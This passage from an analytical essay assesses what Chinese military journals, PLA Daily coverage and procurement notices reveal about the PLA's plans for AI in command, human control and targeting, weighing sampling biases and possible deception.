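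The search terms also influenced the results. Six of CSET's seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability (roughly, a situation in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first). The seventh paired AI with weapons. Unsurprisingly, most of the authors CSET cites thought new technology could upset strategic stability. The worry is real and has lasted. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military researchers feared that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. But articles collected with nuclear keywords can't show how common such fears are among officers who write about other things.

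### AI in command, according to three samples

How confident are PLA authors that AI can help to command a war? The answer changes with the sample.

| Study | Texts on AI | Typical author | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Mainly *PLA Daily*, 2018–2020 | Military commentator | AI will help commanders judge faster and better |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 newspaper articles, 2017–2020 | Military commentator or AMS researcher | Humans should command, with machines taking over much of the tactical work |
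| CSET | 59 journal articles on obstacles, 2020–2022 | Engineer or technical researcher | AI will improve command eventually, but people can't yet trust its advice |

Thomas drew on the same newspaper as Pollpeter and Kerrigan and sometimes, it seems, on the same article. Thomas summarizes an April 2018 article titled "Intelligence War is Coming: Are You Ready?", and Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite "Intelligent Warfare is Knocking, Are You Ready?" from the same month. These are almost certainly two translations of one article, so agreement between the studies is not always independent confirmation.

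*PLA Daily* also has its own position on the subject, which Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, describes as a promise the newspaper has been making for years. Since the newspaper supplied over two-thirds of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample, the majority they found for human command could partly reflect its editors' preferences. But five of the six articles they cite for the shift towards full autonomy also ran in *PLA Daily*. The editors evidently let contributors speculate about machines replacing commanders, at least as long as the contributors also praised human commanders.

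The Chinese writers CSET surveyed seem more doubtful because they were answering a different question. A newspaper commentator usually discusses who should command in a future war, while an engineer discusses whether the software works. The same person could easily believe that humans should command, that AI will one day advise them well, and that today's AI isn't good enough. CSET's search was also poorly suited to finding views on command. Its terms didn't include "command" or "intelligentization", so it could easily have missed an article like the one by Guo and Si that Kania used for her account of command.

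The samples suggest that most authors expect AI to advise commanders, few want it to replace senior commanders, and many of those who write about its technical problems think it isn't ready. No study here tests whether this holds for articles in *China Military Science* after 2018.

### Reading one new issue

Most readers outside China learn about the journal and similar texts from short accounts of one or two items. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* regularly publishes these. In February 2019, for example, it ran Zi Yang's summary of a Chinese book on electronic warfare. The book recommends careful preparation, shared intelligence and strikes on critical nodes such as radars and communications. Thomas then used the summary as evidence that China's 2019 white paper had understated the PLA's abilities. But the book can only show what its authors thought would win an electronic battle,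 not whether the PLA could win one.

Bloomberg also reported on a new issue of *China Military Science* in August 2026, so some outsiders could still read the journal a month after Morris wrote that it seemed to have disappeared from public view. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the issue contains an article by a major general whose name is probably Zhu Xiaoqian in pinyin. Zhu heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, which specializes in communications and the command of ground forces. Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data, display the situation in real time, use algorithms to produce optimal plans, and use AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu also expects cognitive warfare to become the core of advanced combat power and thinks China can gain a large strategic advantage from fairly small investments in unusual deterrent weapons.

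This is good evidence that a general who trains officers in the field argued publicly for automated decisions in 2026. But it doesn't show whether the Central Military Commission or other generals agree, or whether any headquarters has such software.

The meaning of "automate decisions" is uncertain. Zhu could mean choosing a radio frequency, assigning a drone to a target or ordering a brigade to attack, and these would need very different amounts of trust in AI. The summary has also passed from Chinese through English into Ukrainian. It lists "supersonic" weapons among the breakthroughs Zhu wants, probably a mistake for "hypersonic", since supersonic missiles are decades old. Anyone relying on the word "automate" needs to check the Chinese text.

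A second article in the same issue makes Zhu's position look less radical. Researchers from the engineering university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed that humans and machines make decisions together, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and draw up plans. Together, the two articles look more like the mixture that Pollpeter and Kerrigan found five years earlier, whereas Zhu's alone might lead a reader to conclude that the journal was preparing officers to hand decisions over to machines.

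The reader's sorting rule matters even with one article. InternetUA presents Zhu's call for more battlefield data as a glimpse of how China's defence leaders think about AI. Under CSET's rule, which treats recommendations as signs of weakness, the same call would be evidence that the PLA still lacks the data. Both readings are plausible, and the article alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Xi had urged wider military use of AI and autonomous control at a Politburo study session in July, so Zhu may have been following Xi's lead, or may have submitted the article before Xi spoke.

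## Whether the writings reveal plans and capabilities

When a general such as Zhu calls for automated decisions, outsiders know only that Zhu wrote it. An analyst who concludes that the PLA will fight this way must also believe that the institution agrees with Zhu, that it has turned the idea into a funded plan, and that the resulting system works. An analyst who is 70 per cent sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 34 per cent sure of all three.

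An article may not reflect the institution's view, because its author may be lobbying for a budget, repeating Xi's latest phrase or describing a foreign army. Analysts can check by looking for the same position in texts that the institution signs or repeatedly approves. An institution can also believe in an idea for years without funding it, so the evidence for a plan is in orders, budgets and purchases. Even a funded plan can produce software that fails. Only tests, exercises or combat would show whether the software works, and the PLA says little about its tests and has not fought a war recently.

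### American ideas in Chinese articles

PLA authors read a great deal about the American military, so a Western reader may mistake translated American ideas for Chinese plans. The best-documented case is the Third Offset Strategy, which US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. It was meant to restore America's military lead with new technology, including AI, as an earlier "offset" had relied on precision weapons and stealth.

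Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, reported that Chinese publications, including *PLA Daily*, were soon discussing the US strategy regularly. Two air force academics thought the strategy would need a large budget and that the technology would spread too easily for the United States to keep its edge. Three researchers at a Chinese missile company wrote that Russian jamming in Ukraine had pushed the Americans to make their systems more intelligent. The Chinese word for this was 智能化, which the PLA also uses for its own future. A search for that word will therefore return articles about the Pentagon's plans as well as the PLA's.

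Kania noted in 2020 that Chinese military scientists closely examine American strategy and capabilities when they make their own assessments. She had seen this herself when the NDU academic asked her about Deep Green, a software project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The "digital staff officer" that PLA authors imagine does much the same job as Deep Green, so an article describing it may reflect what its author has read about American projects rather than what the PLA intends to build.

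But the PLA's official dictionary had already defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, so Chinese authors did not get the whole idea from Hagel. Wood also warned against assuming that Chinese strategy mirrors American strategy, since China has put much of its effort into weapons, such as anti-ship ballistic missiles, that undercut American strengths. He called his article an initial overview and wanted a more thorough study of authoritative publications. None of the Chinese articles he cited came from *China Military Science*.

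A borrowed idea can still be sincere. In 2016, China was building its own stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, decades after the United States, and it plainly meant to use them. A borrowed idea is better evidence of Chinese thinking when the author adapts it to the PLA's own problems. For example, the two naval authors who complained about paper gunnery records were describing a PLA problem rather than copying DARPA.

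### Human control as a test case

Lim examined what the institution says about human control, using far more text than anyone before. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify each article's themes. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human, typically with phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

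The number of articles affirming human authority rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the newspaper's coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold, from 967 articles to 2,513. Their share of AI coverage therefore rose from roughly 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Articles linking AI to command about tripled over the same period, so articles affirming human authority grew only slightly faster than those linking AI to command. The counts are better evidence that the newspaper has kept to its position than that it has become more insistent.

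Lim acknowledges that keyword counts have limits. They show how often the newspaper frames the issue in a particular way, but they can't replace a close reading of each article. For example, an article that explains human-in-the-loop control in order to argue that war will outgrow it could be hard to classify by keywords.

Lim reads the pattern as evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity. Because the newspaper prints only authorized material, it can show which position the institution has approved unchanged year after year, even as its enthusiasm for AI grew, but not what officers privately believe. Such a commitment has some force whether or not anyone believes it, because officers can quote it against a colleague who wants to hand decisions to software, and foreign analysts would notice if the newspaper dropped it.

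Authorization alone can't support the argument, though, because the *PLA Daily* articles that speculate about full autonomy had approval too. Lim's case depends on repetition, since 153 articles in a year suggest a policy on what to say.

Lim's evidence weakens the expectation in Kania's 2017 report that the PLA might be more ready than the United States to remove humans from control. The PLA would be unlikely to tell its officers three times a week to keep control if it were preparing them to give it up. Kania had already withdrawn most of the claim by 2020 for lack of evidence.

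Still, "final authority" allows for a lot of automation. *PLA Daily* itself describes commanders delegating limited autonomy to machines while keeping the power to intervene. A Chinese missile designer whom Kania quotes expected future cruise missiles to let commanders either control them in real time or "use a fire-and-forget mode". A commander who picks the second option makes the final decision but doesn't control the missile after launch. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes Chinese researchers advertising software that gets past obstacles "without human intervention". They were referring to analyzing satellite data, not deciding to fire, so this doesn't contradict the newspaper either.

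Analysts would learn more from a Chinese regulation on autonomous weapons than from many more journal articles. The US Defense Department has a directive on such weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020.

Lim also doubts that the PLA can keep its promise, because it is running out of experienced commanders. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the commission. According to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), the Politburo had expelled both generals from the Party and the military by September, and key posts were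 still vacant.

Lim thinks Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will make up for their shortcomings. That could plausibly explain buying software to advise officers, but it is a less convincing reason to replace them, since a leader who purges generals to keep control may not want to share it with a program. *PLA Daily* argues that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim finds this argument strikingly professional rather than political, though officers worried about their jobs might also be expected to make it.

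### What PLA units try to buy

A procurement notice is a published request or contract award that shows what a PLA unit wants to buy or has bought. It is better evidence of a plan than an article because a purchase has to be funded. CSET studied the PLA's AI contracts in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), and its recent samples are much larger.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at who sells AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The individual suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned defence companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies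 that reported no state ownership. The number of awards made between May and December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA made in the same two years. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, and read a large subset by hand. PLA units wanted software to predict political events from news and social media, recognize camouflaged people, pick out submarines in sonar data and track satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages.

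Much of this matches the military journals. In 2016 Guo and Si wanted AI to support command, and by 2023 the PLA was trying to buy such support. The requests for deepfakes and for analysis of people's online behaviour fit the interest in cognitive warfare, which also appears in Zhu's article. Other requests correspond to the complaints about data and sensors that CSET had collected from Chinese specialists. Units asked for software to clean up weak sensor signals, records of normal ocean noise and data storage.

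Theorists write about algorithms deciding wars, but most of the PLA's procurement requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many of these projects are prototypes, and that the PLA may not expect all of them to succeed. Most of the targeting requests are for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few are for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA also spends money on more routine uses, such as number-plate readers for its bases and software to find out who has been gambling on their phone.

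The study includes few drone swarms, but only because it largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover separately. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, an article by the same researchers in *Foreign Affairs* reports that the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles. The public requests include no major weapons systems, which the PLA presumably buys in secret.

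Another mismatch concerns computer chips. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices from six months of 2025 in which the PLA requested tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. PLA researchers praised these models for running on Chinese chips and reducing dependence on the West. Yet Probasco and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024 PLA units requested chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD. The PLA's preferences may have changed since, but these requests suggest that "technological sovereignty" was a goal it had not yet reached when it published them.

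The DeepSeek articles also show how little a technical paper can prove about performance. One describes the model as small enough for drones. Authors at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy disagree, writing that its large R1 version is too big for small autonomous platforms and that the more compact V3 reasons less well. Evaluators reported that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. A reader who found only the first paper would have missed this disagreement among people who might have to use the software.

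The closest link between an article and a purchase comes from outside the journal. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", networks that would reassign weapons as a sea battle changed. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025) reports that six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. Six days is far too short for the study to have led to the contract, and the university was probably already working on the idea when it bid. Even so, the study and the contract announcement together are much better evidence of a plan than either document alone.

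Procurement notices also have weaknesses. They leave out classified purchases, and CSET's definition of AI is broad enough to include data storage. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, so some of the "space targeting" requests may be about tracking satellites rather than attacking them. Outsiders can't easily check the requests, which have disappeared from the web and which Probasco and colleagues don't cite individually. The funding claims in Kania's 2017 report are also hard to check because it gives no sources for them.

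CSET presents this work in its *Letter from the Director* as a way to assess what China will do, but the wish list's authors say they can't tell whether the requests led to workable products or whether the PLA adopted them.

### The 2026 evidence of use

Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that Xi gave the PLA a more explicit push on 30 July 2026, when he told the Politburo to enhance the "military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an intelligent military system. Xinhua's Chinese text uses 智能化 for the system, the same word the journal's theorists use. The speech is strong evidence that the leadership wants more military AI, but the published account doesn't mention command decisions or human control, and it gives no budget or timetable for AI. Xi also asked for rigorous testing under combat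 conditions and better supervision of major projects, which suggests that he does not take the results for granted.

A few days later, a state television documentary for the PLA's 99th anniversary showed something more concrete, an AI system that the air force uses to plan large strikes. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in Newsweek Japan's *中国軍「AI作戦立案」の衝撃* that the system ranks targets from hundreds of candidates, coordinates dozens of formations and assigns tasks to more than 100 tactical units. 彭 (2026) adds in the Taiwanese news report *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI 自動排序攻擊目標、分配作戰任務* that the system arranges the waves of an attack and analyses the process from choosing targets to assessing damage.

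This closely matches what military authors had been asking for. Zhu's call for algorithms that produce optimal plans looks much less speculative if the air force already has one. It also fits *PLA Daily*'s formula, since the system helps commanders to plan. But a commander with a few minutes to check hundreds of ranked targets may do little more than approve the list, in which case the newspaper's promise would be literally true but mean very little. Mako asks whether humans will end up in this role.

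The broadcast is evidence that the air force has a system, rather than only wanting one. Mako reports that the air force has already used it in several missions. Outsiders don't know what those missions were, so they can't tell whether the system plans well when an enemy is jamming its data and moving the targets. An anniversary documentary is also unlikely to include the failures. Kania's warning that nobody can judge a weapon's autonomy from its appearance applies here too.

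Foreign personnel who encounter the PLA can provide another kind of check. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on interviews with military personnel and officials from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan, some of whom had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. Such people can see how well a pilot flies or how a ship manoeuvres, but they are less likely to know whether a person or a program drew up the plan.

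### Deception, persuasion and teaching

The PLA may be writing these articles for foreign readers, since exaggerating its AI capabilities might deter the United States and stressing human control might make China look responsible. Kania cautions that when technical information is scarce, what the PLA discloses may be misdirection or disinformation.

Chinese analysts have had the same suspicion about American texts. According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some of them thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weakness, while others took it as a serious attempt to stay ahead. Americans who remember how openly the Pentagon argued about the strategy will probably find the hoax theory far-fetched, which is a reason to be equally slow to assume that every Chinese article is a hoax.

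Writers more often exaggerate to persuade other Chinese people than to deceive foreigners. An engineer wants a grant, a college president wants attention for the college's subject, and an editor wants to please the CMC. This bias is also easier to correct for than a secret deception campaign, because analysts can usually tell from an author's job what the author has to gain.

The best argument for taking the writings seriously is that the PLA needs them. It has to teach a very large officer corps a common set of ideas, and officers have to be able to say when an idea won't work. If the journal were full of false doctrine meant to mislead foreign readers, its Chinese readers would learn the false doctrine too. The PLA could correct them in classified classes, but that would take a lot of work. Procurement notices are even harder to fake on a large scale, because a company can't build what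 a PLA unit wants if the notice describes something else. Probasco and colleagues think the requests are so specific because the PLA wants bids from commercial firms that have never worked for it.

The PLA has also closed off some of its newspapers, which would be a strange way to treat propaganda for foreigners.
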